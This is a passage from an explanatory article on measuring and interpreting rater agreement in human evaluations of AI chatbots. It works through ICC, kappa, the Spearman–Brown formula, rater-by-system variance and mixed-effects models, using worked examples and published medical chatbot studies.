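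Ignoring disagreement can also affect chatbot training. Many developers use a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how good a response is. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators had split as when they had agreed. A chatbot trained with such a model would learn one group's taste as if everyone shared it. Their alternative, which predicts a range of scores for each response, was better at identifying pairs of responses that annotators disagreed about.

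The two positions conflict less when researchers are comparing two AI systems, because they can report both the average and each rater's preference from the same scores. If a psychiatrist who puts safety first and one who focuses on culture prefer the same chatbot, the comparison doesn't depend on whose standard is right, but if they prefer different chatbots, the average depends on who is on the panel.

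Ratings can also depend on which population the annotators come from. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement between groups of annotators on individual items, which a ranking of only a few systems can hide.

This problem may appear in Jafari and colleagues' results. For boundaries, the psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.92 points for GPT-5's responses, compared with 0.65 to 0.76 for the other three models. If some psychiatrists were just consistently stricter than others, the differences would be about the same for every model, so the psychiatrists may also have disagreed about how GPT-5 compared with the others.

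## Can the average of disagreeing raters be reliable?

The average of several raters can be reliable even when no single rater is, if the raters respond to the same thing to some extent and their errors are unrelated. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had a single-rater ICC of 0.204 for empathy. If their disagreement had been random error, the average of 16 such psychiatrists would have had a reliability of 0.80.

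### One rater's score or the panel's average

Fleiss' kappa compares individual scores two at a time, so it describes how interchangeable the raters are. A single-rater ICC measures how well one rater's scores distinguish the responses. But most chatbot studies average the raters' scores for each response before comparing the systems. Researchers therefore need the reliability of the average, which is how well the averaged scores distinguish the responses.

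*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) advises researchers to choose between the two figures based on how they will use the scores. If a hospital plans to have one nurse check each chatbot answer, it needs the single-rater figure, even if five nurses took part in the reliability study. If it plans to average three nurses' scores, it needs the figure for the mean of three.

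### The Spearman–Brown formula

The two figures are linked by a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Suppose each score is the response's true level plus an error. Call the variance between responses S and the variance of the errors E, which includes differences in severity. The derivation has three steps:

1. For one rater, reliability is r = S / (S + E).
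2. Now average k raters. The response's true level is the same in every score, so S doesn't change. The errors partly cancel. If they are independent, their sum has a variance of kE, and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves E / k.
3. The reliability of the average is therefore S / (S + E / k). If we set the total variance S + E to 1, then S is r and E is 1 − r, which gives

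reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Single-rater reliability | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 16 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The first few extra raters help most. If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, going from three raters to ten raises the reliability of their average rating by 0.25, while adding six more raises it by only 0.06.

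### How many raters does a study need?

Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)]

For a target of 0.8, this gives 16 raters when r is 0.2 and 10 (rounded up from 9.3) when r is 0.3. Few chatbot studies have that many. The rheumatology study by Kremer and colleagues had five rheumatologists and a single-rater ICC of 0.109, so it would have needed 33 rheumatologists to reach 0.8.

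*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting people's ratings of words, suggests that 10 to 20 raters are usually enough for Likert ratings. It recommends starting with 12 people, calculating the reliability of their average and using the formula to decide how many more to recruit. The advice is sensible, but the guide's worked example contains an arithmetic error. It states that if 12 people reach a reliability of 0.6, about 20 people in total are needed to reach 0.8. The correct total is 32, because 20 people would reach only 0.71.

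A pilot's estimate of single-rater reliability is uncertain, so it is safer to plan for a value at the low end of its confidence interval. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively AI models draw, does this. It started from an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, where single-rater reliability for creativity was 0.39. A typical drawing there had eight ratings, whose average had a reliability of 0.84. With the number of raters that *PainterBench* chose, the creativity average has an estimated reliability of 0.85, or 0.76 at the low end of the interval.

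### Averaging in the ten-response example

In the ten-response example, averaging four raters leaves the variance between responses at 0.713 but divides the severity and leftover variances by four. This raises the absolute-agreement ICC from 0.70 to 0.90:

0.713 / [0.713 + (0.163 + 0.137) / 4] = 0.90

Averaging improves agreement in these scores. Raters 1 and 4 gave the same score to only two of the ten responses, but their average matches the average of Raters 2 and 3 for six responses and differs from it by half a point for the other four.

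That pairing makes the averages look more reliable because it puts the most severe rater with the most lenient one. If we instead pair Rater 1 with Rater 2 and Rater 3 with Rater 4, the two averages match on only two responses and differ by a mean of 0.6 points. Averaging reduces the effect of severity only to the extent that a panel happens to include both severe and lenient raters.

For comparing responses, though, rater severity doesn't matter if the same people score everything. The consistency ICC, which leaves severity out, is 0.95 for the mean of four raters. But if different raters score different responses, part of the severity variance counts as error even in a comparison, and that part grows as the responses share fewer raters (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*). *Intraclass correlation*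 (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends reporting both the absolute-agreement and the consistency ICC whenever the consistency figure is noticeably higher, because the gap is a sign of systematic differences between raters.

### Why Fleiss' kappa doesn't belong in the formula

Putting a published Fleiss' kappa into the Spearman–Brown formula gives the wrong reliability for scores on a five-point scale. In the ten-response example, a kappa of 0.304 would give a reliability of 0.64 for the mean of four raters, but the actual reliability is 0.90. A researcher aiming for 0.8 would conclude that the study needed 10 raters, when two would be enough.

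The derivation divides up variance, which depends on how far apart the scores are, but Fleiss' kappa doesn't account for that distance. Kappa with quadratic weights works much better. In the example its value is 0.67, which the formula turns into 0.89, almost the right answer.

Yes-or-no ratings have no distances to ignore, so plain Fleiss' kappa can go into the formula. The result applies to the share of raters who said yes, which is a kind of average, but not to a majority vote. In their study of chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease, Yu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if at least three of the five clinicians said it was. Their Fleiss' kappa of 0.854 is for individual verdicts, and the formula can't convert it into a figure for the majority verdict.

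### A test with two new panels

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two sets of combined ratings, each made from k raters. This is more general than the reliability of an average because it covers majority votes as well as means, but measuring it directly requires a second panel.

Wong and Paritosh tested the idea on WordSim-353, 353 word pairs that researchers use to check whether software can judge how similar two words are. In the original, 13 people scored every pair from 1 to 10, and later researchers used only the averages. Wong and Paritosh had paid online workers repeat the scoring twice, with 13 new scores per pair each time. They then drew between one and 13 scores per pair from each repetition, averaged them and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of averages.

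| | One rater | Mean of 13 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two new panels (alpha) | 0.574 | 0.940 |
| Original panel (ICC) | 0.590 | 0.950 |

Given a single-rater reliability of 0.574, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.946 for the average of 13 raters. Wong and Paritosh observed 0.940. In a harder test, they estimated single-rater reliability from only two scores per pair, and the formula's predictions still followed the observed values closely up to 13 raters.

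This is good evidence that the formula works when the groups of raters are similar. Both new panels came from the same online marketplace and followed the same instructions, so the test doesn't cover panels with different training or values. Word similarity is also simpler to rate than empathy, and the single-rater reliability of 0.574 is higher than in many chatbot studies.

### Five clinicians and 252 responses

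The table shows how averaging affected the reliability of chatbot ratings in the study by Yu and colleagues. It gives the absolute-agreement ICCs, with 95% confidence intervals, for one clinician and for the mean of all five.

| Quality | One clinician | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.552 (0.496 to 0.608) | 0.860 (0.831 to 0.886) |
| Accuracy | 0.647 (0.597 to 0.696) | 0.902 (0.881 to 0.920) |
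| Overall quality | 0.678 (0.631 to 0.724) | 0.913 (0.895 to 0.929) |

Yu and colleagues treated 0.75 as the minimum acceptable reliability for an average. A single clinician's empathy scores would fall well below that, but the average of three would have met it (0.79), and the average of five exceeds it comfortably.

The Spearman–Brown formula turns the single-rater figure of 0.552 into the averaged figure of 0.860 exactly, and it reproduces the other two rows as well. The right-hand column therefore isn't separate evidence that the clinicians agreed, and any doubt about a single-rater figure also applies to the averaged one.

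The 0.860 also applies to responses from all six chatbots together. In the ten-response example, the mean of four raters has a reliability of 0.90 across both systems. Responses from the same system are more alike, so the reliability is only 0.64 within System A and 0.47 within System B. Reliability was probably also lower within each chatbot in the kidney study. About half of ChatGPT's 42 average empathy scores were exactly 4.00, so those averages do little to identify its most empathetic answers.

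### When a panel is too small

Averaging doesn't always make ratings acceptably reliable. In Kara and Işık (2026), *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three neurosurgeons scored 90 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions about recovering from back surgery. They used four-point scales, and the quality score was the sum of their ratings for clarity, completeness, relevance and patient safety. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

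| Quality | ICC, one surgeon | ICC, mean of three | Surgeons needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.154 | 0.353 | 17 |
| Clarity | 0.211 | 0.445 | 12 |
| Patient safety | 0.246 | 0.494 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 0.250 | 0.500 | 9 |
| Completeness | 0.324 | 0.590 | 7 |
| Quality score | 0.524 | 0.768 | 3 |

Even after averaging, more than half of the variance in the relevance, clarity and safety scores came from error. Kara and Işık call their findings on those three qualities provisional. Restricted range probably contributed to the low figures, at least for accuracy, where 77% of the individual scores were the maximum of 4.

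The quality score is more reliable than any of its four parts because adding up several questions cancels error in the same way as adding raters. Spearman and Brown were originally interested in this effect of test length: a longer test is usually more reliable than a shorter one. A researcher who can't afford more raters could ask each rater several questions about empathy instead of one, though a rater who misreads a response may make the same mistake in every answer.

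If raters' scores are uncorrelated (r = 0), adding more raters won't help, because the formula gives 0 for any k. The emergency-care study by Gerhardinger and colleagues may be such a case. Its ICCs were −0.175 for empathy and 0.054 for appropriate length and level of detail. These figures probably already describe the average of all eight experts, because a single-rater ICC for eight people and 15 questions can't be lower than about −0.15.

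### What averaging can't do

Averaging can't remove a bias that all the raters share. Suppose that 30% of the variance in individual scores comes from how empathetic the responses are, 20% from their length, which every rater rewards, and 50% from each rater's own errors. The ICC counts the first two as agreement, so it is 0.50 for one rater, 0.83 for the mean of five and 0.98 for the mean of 50. But empathy accounts for only 50% of the variance in the mean of five and 59% in the mean of 50, and its share can't exceed 60% however many raters we add. The orthodontists who gave longer answers higher scores may have had such a bias.

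Raters who confer can make the same mistakes, which breaks the assumption that their errors are independent. Yu and colleagues avoided this by letting the clinicians discuss only the practice responses. The prediction is exact only if the raters are also interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* applies the formula to a panel of five AI judges but treats the result as an upper bound, because the judges came from different companies and differed in ways that averaging might not remove.

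A reliable average also doesn't make a small panel representative of a population. The 0.860 in the kidney study is roughly the correlation we would expect between the five clinicians' average ratings and those of five more clinicians like them. All five worked in large hospitals and no patients took part, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their empathy scores may not reflect whether patients feel understood. Adding fifty more clinicians would give a very precise estimate of what clinicians think, but it wouldn't show what patients think. Ten Hove and colleagues note more generally that raters chosen for convenience aren't a random sample, so the results may not apply to the wider group.

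Averaging also cannot turn opposed standards, like those of the three psychiatrists, into one standard. A larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of the compromise between them.

### Why studies should report both figures

With enough raters, the average score from almost any panel looks highly reliable. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 recordings of people speaking a second language. The reliability of the average was about 0.98, while single-rater reliability for fluency was 0.371. Someone who saw only the 0.98 might wrongly assume that any examiner would give a learner much the same mark.

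The averaged figure can also hide differences between panels. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* split its participants into four groups of 254 to 279 people by how many points they had earned in a game built around the rating task. All four groups judged the same six items. For ratings of completeness, the ICC for the average rounded to 1.00 in every group, but the single-rater ICC ranged from 0.51 to 0.77.

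Reporting only the single-rater figure is also misleading, because it understates the reliability of the average. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated AI-written interpretations on three criteria. The single-rater ICCs were a modest 0.492 to 0.545, but the study used the averaged ratings, which were acceptably reliable.

Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both the single-rater and the averaged reliability, because the single-rater figure describes the rating process and the averaged one describes the data that other people will use. They expect some readers to be uneasy when researchers raise reliability by buying more ratings instead of writing better instructions, and those readers can use the single-rater figure to judge the instructions. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether labels such as "fair" and "substantial" should apply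 to averages.

If a paper gives only the reliability of the average, R, readers can work backwards to the single-rater figure:

r = R / [k − (k − 1)R]

A reliability of 0.80 for the average rating implies a single-rater reliability of 0.57 if the panel had three raters and 0.29 if it had ten. Readers can calculate this only if the paper states the number of raters and which kind of ICC it used. Koo and Li found no common standard for reporting such details in clinical research.

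## Can a difference between two AI systems be trusted when agreement is only fair?

A difference between two AI systems can be trusted even when agreement is only "fair", if the raters tend to favour the same system and the study has enough responses. Fleiss' kappa measures neither. It falls when one rater is stricter than another, even though this may not affect the comparison, and it doesn't show whether half the panel prefers the other system.

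### The variance of a difference

Suppose the same k raters score N responses from each of two systems. We can write each score as a sum:

score = system's true mean + response effect + rater severity + rater-by-system effect + residual

The response effect is how much better or worse a response is than its system's average. The rater-by-system effect is how much a rater favours one system, apart from the rater's general strictness or leniency. The residual is whatever remains, such as the effect of a rater misreading one sentence.

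To get the variance of the gap between the two systems' means, we follow each part through the averaging and the subtraction:

1. Each mean includes the average of N response effects, which has a variance of response variance / N.
2. Both means include the average severity of the same k raters, so subtracting one mean from the other removes it.
3. Each mean includes the average of k rater-by-system effects, with a variance of rater-by-system variance / k.
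4. Each mean includes the average of Nk residuals, with a variance of residual variance / (Nk).
5. If the remaining parts are independent for the two systems, their variances add up, which doubles each term.

The result is

variance of the difference = 2 × response variance / N + 2 × rater-by-system variance / k + 2 × residual variance / (Nk)

More responses reduce the first and third terms but not the second. If raters favour different systems, only more raters can help.

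Differences in rater severity lower kappa but don't appear in the formula. Real variation among one system's responses raises kappa because it gives raters more to tell apart, but it also makes the gap between the systems less certain.

If each system has its own panel of k raters, rater severity no longer cancels, and the variance of the difference grows by 2 × severity variance / k. If both systems answer the same questions, question difficulty cancels, just as severity does when the systems share raters. The response variance in the formula then covers only the variation that the two answers to a question don't share.

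### The gap in the ten-response example

In the ten-response example, System A's mean is 4.2 and System B's is 2.7, so the gap is 1.5 points. The response variance averages 0.10 within the two systems and the residual variance averages 0.15, which gives:

| Source | Variance | Contribution to the variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0.10 | 2 × 0.10 / 5 = 0.040 |
| Rater-by-system effects | 0 | 0 |
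| Residual | 0.15 | 2 × 0.15 / 20 = 0.015 |
| Total | | 0.055 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.055, or about 0.23. The gap is more than six times as large, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.0. The raters' kappas within each system were close to zero, but that doesn't weaken this result.

The rater-by-system variance is estimated at zero because the gap between the two systems varies so little from rater to rater (1.4, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.4). The standard deviation of these gaps is 0.12, whereas residual error alone would produce about 0.24. The scores therefore show no sign that the raters differed in how much they preferred System A.

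Separate panels would have made the comparison much less reliable. If Raters 1 and 2 had scored only System A and Raters 3 and 4 only System B, the gap would have been 0.9. If the panels had been swapped, it would have been 2.1. The variance in rater severity in the example is 0.163, so giving each system its own four raters would raise the standard error of the gap from 0.23 to 0.37.

### The same kappa with a divided panel

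Here are invented scores from another panel of four. To keep the arithmetic simple, Raters 1 and 2 give identical scores, and so do Raters 3 and 4.

| Response | Raters 1 and 2 | Raters 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 5 |
| A2 | 5 | 4 |
| A3 | 4 | 3 |
| A4 | 4 | 2 |
| B1 | 3 | 3 |
| B2 | 3 | 4 |
| B3 | 2 | 4 |
| B4 | 4 | 5 |

Half of all rater pairs match and chance agreement is 0.281, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.304, as in the ten-response example. But Raters 1 and 2 favour System A by 1.5 points, while Raters 3 and 4 favour System B by 0.5 points.

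The average gap is 0.5 in favour of System A. The four raters' gaps (+1.5, +1.5, −0.5 and −0.5) have a standard deviation of 1.15, so the standard error over raters is 1.15 / √4, or 0.58. With only four raters, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, from −1.3 to 2.3, so another panel could easily prefer System B.

Collecting more responses would not solve this. With 400 responses from each system and the same pattern of scores, the standard error over responses would be only 0.06, and an ordinary test would give a p-value far below 0.001. That p-value would be correct for these four raters, whose average does favour System A, but it would provide almost no evidence about how another four would score the systems. The study would need about 22 raters to reduce the standard error over raters to 0.25.

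Panels of AI models can also disagree in this way. Liu and colleagues had language models check about 29,000 chatbot answers, partly to see whether a patient's writing style affected the advice. OLMo's ratings of one chatbot's answers showed more advice to seek care when patients wrote with little detail than when they wrote with a lot. Qwen's ratings of the same answers showed the opposite, and both results were statistically significant. The study compared writing styles, not AI systems, but a study with either model as its only rater would have reported a firm conclusion.

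### Random error usually hides differences

Random error in the ratings spreads the scores out, so the gap between the two systems is smaller compared with the spread. The expected gap in points stays the same, as long as the ends of the scale don't cut off the error.

Researchers often report a standardised difference, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If reliability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between responses, the observed standard deviation equals the true one divided by √reliability. Dividing the gap by this larger figure gives

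observed standardised difference = true standardised difference × √reliability

In Jafari and colleagues' study, the single-rater ICC for the three psychiatrists' empathy ratings was 0.204. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of their ratings has a reliability of 0.435. At that reliability, a true standardised difference of 0.5 would appear as 0.33.

The required sample size grows by a factor of 1 / reliability, here about 2.3. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 63 responses from each system if the scores contained no error, and about 145 with this much error. Reliability here means reliability within each system, which is usually lower than the published figure for all the systems together.

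This is why Hallgren worries that studies with low reliability will miss real differences. A non-significant result from such a study is therefore only weak evidence that two systems are equally good. But noisy ratings aren't a good reason to dismiss a significant difference, because a correct test has already allowed for the noise.

Some scepticism is still warranted, however, because noisy studies exaggerate the differences they detect. Suppose the true gap is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.15. A measured gap would have to be at least 0.294 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true gap by at least 47%.

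False positives also make up a larger share of the significant results when real differences are hard to detect. Suppose researchers run 100 comparisons, and the systems differ in half of them. If they detect 80% of the real differences, they will find 40, along with two or three false ones. If noise reduces the detection rate to 30%, they will find only 15 real differences, but still two or three false ones. The share of false positives rises from about 6% to 14%.

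### How false differences arise

A bias shared by all the raters can create a false difference. If they all reward long answers, the wordier system will win, no matter how many raters and responses the study has.

Treating every rating as independent can also produce false positives. Suppose 40 raters scored the ten responses in our example, with the same variances as before. Each system would have 200 ratings, and a test that treated them as independent would give a standard error of 0.06 for the gap. The correct figure is 0.20, because the ratings still cover only five responses from each system. A gap of 0.2 would look highly significant in that test, although five new responses from each system could easily reverse it.

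### A clear difference and a doubtful one

*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026), a study of end-of-life communication in intensive care, shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. The researchers wrote 15 questions that patients or their families might ask. Each question got three answers, one written by a physician, one by ChatGPT, and one drafted by ChatGPT and revised by a physician. Thirty doctors and nurses and 15 laypeople scored all 45 answers for empathy from 1 to 5. The doctors and nurses also scored medical validity.

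Agreement was low. The single-rater ICC was 0.283 for empathy among the professionals, 0.282 among the laypeople and 0.116 for medical validity.

For their main test, Kokita and colleagues averaged each rater's 15 scores for each type of answer, then compared these averages within raters. They also fitted a model to the individual ratings.

| Comparison | Gap in the rating-level model (95% interval) | p, rating-level model | p, rater-level test |
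|---|---|---|---|
| Revised drafts minus physicians, empathy, professionals | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.10) | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Revised drafts minus physicians, empathy, laypeople | 1.21 (1.03 to 1.40) | < 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Revised drafts minus physicians, validity | 0.42 (0.33 to 0.50) | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| ChatGPT minus physicians, empathy, professionals | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) | 0.054 | > 0.999 |
| ChatGPT minus physicians, empathy, laypeople | 0.22 (0.04 to 0.40) | 0.016 | > 0.999 |
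| ChatGPT minus physicians, validity | −0.17 (−0.26 to −0.08) | < 0.001 | 0.210 |

The advantage of the revised drafts holds up in both analyses. The three differences between ChatGPT and the physicians are smaller. None is significant in the rater-level test, but two are in the rating-level model.

That model allowed for some raters being stricter and some questions being harder to answer well. It didn't allow for ChatGPT writing an unusually good or bad answer to a particular question, so it counted 30 ratings of one answer as 30 pieces of evidence about ChatGPT. It also had no term for raters preferring different types of answer. Its intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

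The rater-level test does account for differences in preference, but it uses ranks, which makes it less sensitive to small gaps, and it treats the 15 questions as fixed. Neither analysis estimates what would happen with a new set of texts.

The empathy gap of 0.98 is about 16 times its standard error, so it would probably remain significant in a better analysis, even if the true standard error were five times as large. The validity gap of −0.17 would no longer be significant if its standard error doubled. The revised drafts were about twice as long as ChatGPT's unedited answers, but length doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because adjusting for it hardly changed them.

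Only seven intensive care physicians wrote or revised the answers, and in any given scenario the physicians who wrote were different from those who revised. Some of the advantage could therefore come from differences between the physicians.

### Three orthodontists and three chatbots

Ozcan and Allaf defend the results of their orthodontic study against the charge of low agreement. Three orthodontists scored answers to 60 patient scenarios in English and Turkish. Most of Gemini's Turkish answers broke off partway, so the main comparison used only the 60 English answers from each model. Gemini's mean empathy score was 4.07, significantly higher than GPT-4o's 3.89 (p = 0.016) and Claude's 3.83 (p = 0.001).

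For empathy, the ICC for the average of the three orthodontists' ratings was 0.56, which the study calls "moderate", and ordinal alpha was 0.30. The two figures are consistent, because a reliability of 0.56 for the average of three raters implies 0.30 for one.

However, both figures combine the English and Turkish answers, and the Turkish ones scored about 0.7 points lower. The raters' agreement about that large gap raises the ICC. If their errors were about the same size in both languages, the published means and standard deviations imply a reliability of only about 0.1 for the English answers' average empathy scores.

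This hardly affects the comparison between the models. Gemini's lead over Claude is 0.23, which is 3.5 times its standard error of about 0.065. The standard error already includes the noise in the scores, and 60 answers from each model were enough to detect the lead despite that noise.

Accuracy is an even more extreme case, with an ICC of 0.03, mainly because nearly all the answers got similar scores. That similarity also makes the 95% interval for the gap between Gemini and Claude narrow, at about 0.08 points either side of zero. The orthodontists didn't reliably agree on which answers were more accurate, but their scores rule out all but a tiny average difference between the two models on this scale.

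Ozcan and Allaf give several reasons for thinking that rater disagreement didn't produce their results. One is that every difference between models kept its direction and significance after they adjusted for rater severity. In a trial run, the three orthodontists' mean scores had ranged from 3.31 to 4.17, so in the main study the researchers shifted each rater's scores to a common mean. They argue that the differences would not have held after this adjustment if rater disagreement had caused them.

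But this check was almost certain to pass. All three orthodontists scored every answer, so adding a constant to one orthodontist's scores raises all the models' means equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Cutting off adjusted scores at 1 and 5 could change the gaps only slightly. The results would have matched even if each orthodontist had preferred a different model.

A better check is to analyse each rater separately. All three orthodontists ranked the models in the same order for empathy, and also for comprehensiveness and personalisation. If they had ranked them at random, their orders would have matched once in 36 times. This is good evidence that a single enthusiastic rater didn't create Gemini's lead.

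Agreement among three raters on which model is better is weaker evidence about what other orthodontists would prefer. For any two models, three raters with no real preference would all favor the same one a quarter of the time. That probability falls below 5% only with six or more raters. The size of each rater's gap between the models would be more informative, but the paper's main text gives only the rankings. For example, gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would average 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval across raters would run from −0.15 to 0.61.

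Adjusting for answer length casts more doubt on what Gemini's lead means, because it turned the lead of 0.23 over Claude into a non-significant deficit of 0.06 (p = 0.45). However, the models' answers barely overlapped in length. The average across all three models was about 367 words, but Claude's longest English answer had 355 words and GPT-4o's had 357. Comparing the models at the average length therefore means extrapolating Claude's and GPT-4o's scores to answers longer than any they wrote. A fairer test would prompt all three models to write answers of similar length.

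Ozcan and Allaf also worry that they collected only one answer to each prompt, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. This matters for judging how well a model handles one scenario. But the standard error of the average over 60 scenarios already includes this variation, because it is part of the response variance.

Together, the checks show that these three orthodontists found Gemini's English answers slightly more empathetic. They don't show that orthodontists in general would agree, or that Gemini would still be rated higher if its answers were as short as the others'.

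### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates how the system, the rater and the question each affect a score, all at once, instead of averaging the scores first. The system is a fixed effect because the researchers want to measure the difference between these specific systems. Raters and questions are random effects, which the model treats as samples from larger populations. They are "crossed" if each rater scores answers to every question.

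For two systems that answer the same questions, a full model has these terms:

| Term | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| System | The gap that the study wants to estimate |
| Rater | Some raters are stricter than others |
| Question | Some questions get better answers from every system |
| Response | A system answers one question unusually well or badly |
| Rater-by-system | Raters differ in which system they favour, or by how much |

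Many studies leave out some of these terms. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), on diabetes counselling, includes random effects for the case and the rater in its main model. Kokita and colleagues' model has them for the question and the rater. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), on AI counselling in Japanese, uses random effects for the evaluator and the transcript. Each transcript comes from a single AI counsellor, so the transcript term serves as the response term in the table.

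None of the three models includes a rater-by-system term. Their rater term accounts only for how harshly each rater scores, which cancels out of the comparison between systems when every rater scores every response. The p-value therefore doesn't account for raters disagreeing about which system is better, though readers might assume it does when a paper reports a "random effect for rater".

Omitting the question term causes a different problem by increasing the variance of the gap between models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers tests in which questions come in related groups. In such tests, a term for the group alone does little to help the comparison, because only the question term accounts for all the models having answered the same question.

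A mixed model can't make up for having too few raters. With three or four, it can barely estimate the rater-by-system variance, and the software may return an estimate of zero. Reporting each rater's gap between the two systems is then more informative than a complicated model.

An ordinal mixed model deals with the objection that the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. It assumes that each rater has a continuous impression of a response, which four thresholds divide into the five scores. For each score c from 1 to 4, one common version is

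log(probability of a score above c / probability of c or lower) = system effect + rater effect + question effect − threshold c

The model applies the same system effect at every threshold. Suppose System B gets a 5 on 20% of its responses and at least a 4 on 70%. If System A has twice System B's odds of scoring above each threshold, it will get a 5 on 33% and at least a 4 on 82%. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps between ratings don't have to be equal.

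Ozcan and Allaf fitted ordinal models to the orthodontists' individual scores and got results consistent with those of their linear models. Kokita and colleagues used a simpler version that only separated scores of 4 or higher from scores of 3 or lower. They estimated that professionals would give at least a 4 for empathy to 85% of the revised drafts, 43% of the physicians' answers and 42% of ChatGPT's. Percentages like these are easier to interpret than a gap of 0.98 points.

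### More raters or more responses?

Researchers can use the variance formula to help decide how to divide a fixed number of ratings between raters and responses. The table below assumes 500 ratings for each system, the response and residual variances from the ten-response example, and the same raters for every response from both systems. A rater-by-system variance of 0.02 means that raters' true gaps between the two systems vary around the average gap with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

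| Raters | Responses from each system | Standard error, raters share one preference | Standard error, rater-by-system variance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

If all raters have the same preference, it is best to use one rater and as many responses as possible. Even a modest difference in preferences changes that. The best number of raters is then

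k = √(ratings per system × rater-by-system variance / response variance)

which is 10 here. Researchers seldom know the rater-by-system variance in advance, but the table suggests that anything from 5 to 20 raters would be reasonable under these assumptions.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulation to study a related choice. From real sets of labels, such as safety ratings of chatbot conversations, they simulated one model that labelled items just as people do and another that was slightly off. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two apart reliably.

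The answer depended on the scoring method. In the table below, "accuracy" is how often a model's most common label matched people's most common label, and "spread of labels" is how closely the model reproduced the full range of people's answers.

| Collection | Accuracy: total ratings (per item) | Spread of labels: total ratings (per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
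| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive texts, 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

Many items with one or two ratings each worked better for accuracy, while many ratings of fewer items worked better for comparing the spread of labels. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, concludes that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten.

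That advice doesn't carry over directly to studies that compare mean empathy scores. Estimating the spread of opinion about one item takes many ratings of that item, but estimating a system's mean doesn't require many ratings per item. The stronger reason to use more raters is that they may favour different systems. The 2025 simulation leaves this out because it treats ratings of different items as independent.

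A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), corrects that assumption using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. It compared simulated panels that drew new raters for every conversation with panels that kept the same raters throughout, as in a real study. For a measure based on the spread of labels, keeping the same raters raised the p-value from 0.020 to 0.032 with 1,000 ratings, and the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100.

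The effect was larger for a collection of social media comments, where each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. An analysis that ignores who gave each rating can therefore make a study look much more conclusive than it is.

### Checks for a reader

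These checks need only a study's methods section and its main results:

1. **Did the same raters score every system?** If not, differences in severity may have created the gap, and the study needs to adjust for them.
2. **Which system did each rater favour, and by how much?** Similar gaps for every rater are better evidence than a high kappa. With three or four raters, unanimity about the direction alone could easily be luck.
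3. **What did the test count?** Five raters who score 50 answers produce 250 ratings but only 50 answers. If the test treats the 250 as independent, the p-value is probably too small.
4. **How large is the gap in points, and how wide is its interval?** A gap of 0.2 on a five-point scale can be significant and still make no difference to a patient.
5. **Could the raters have rewarded something else?** Compare the lengths of the systems' answers first. If they hardly overlap, a statistical adjustment can't settle the matter.
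6. **If there was no significant difference, how large a gap could the study have missed?** An interval from −0.6 to 0.7 doesn't show that two systems are equally good.
7. **Whose opinion does the result describe?** Three orthodontists' scores are evidence about what those three people prefer, and weaker evidence about other orthodontists or patients.

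## Do clearer rubrics, direct comparisons or AI judges raise agreement?

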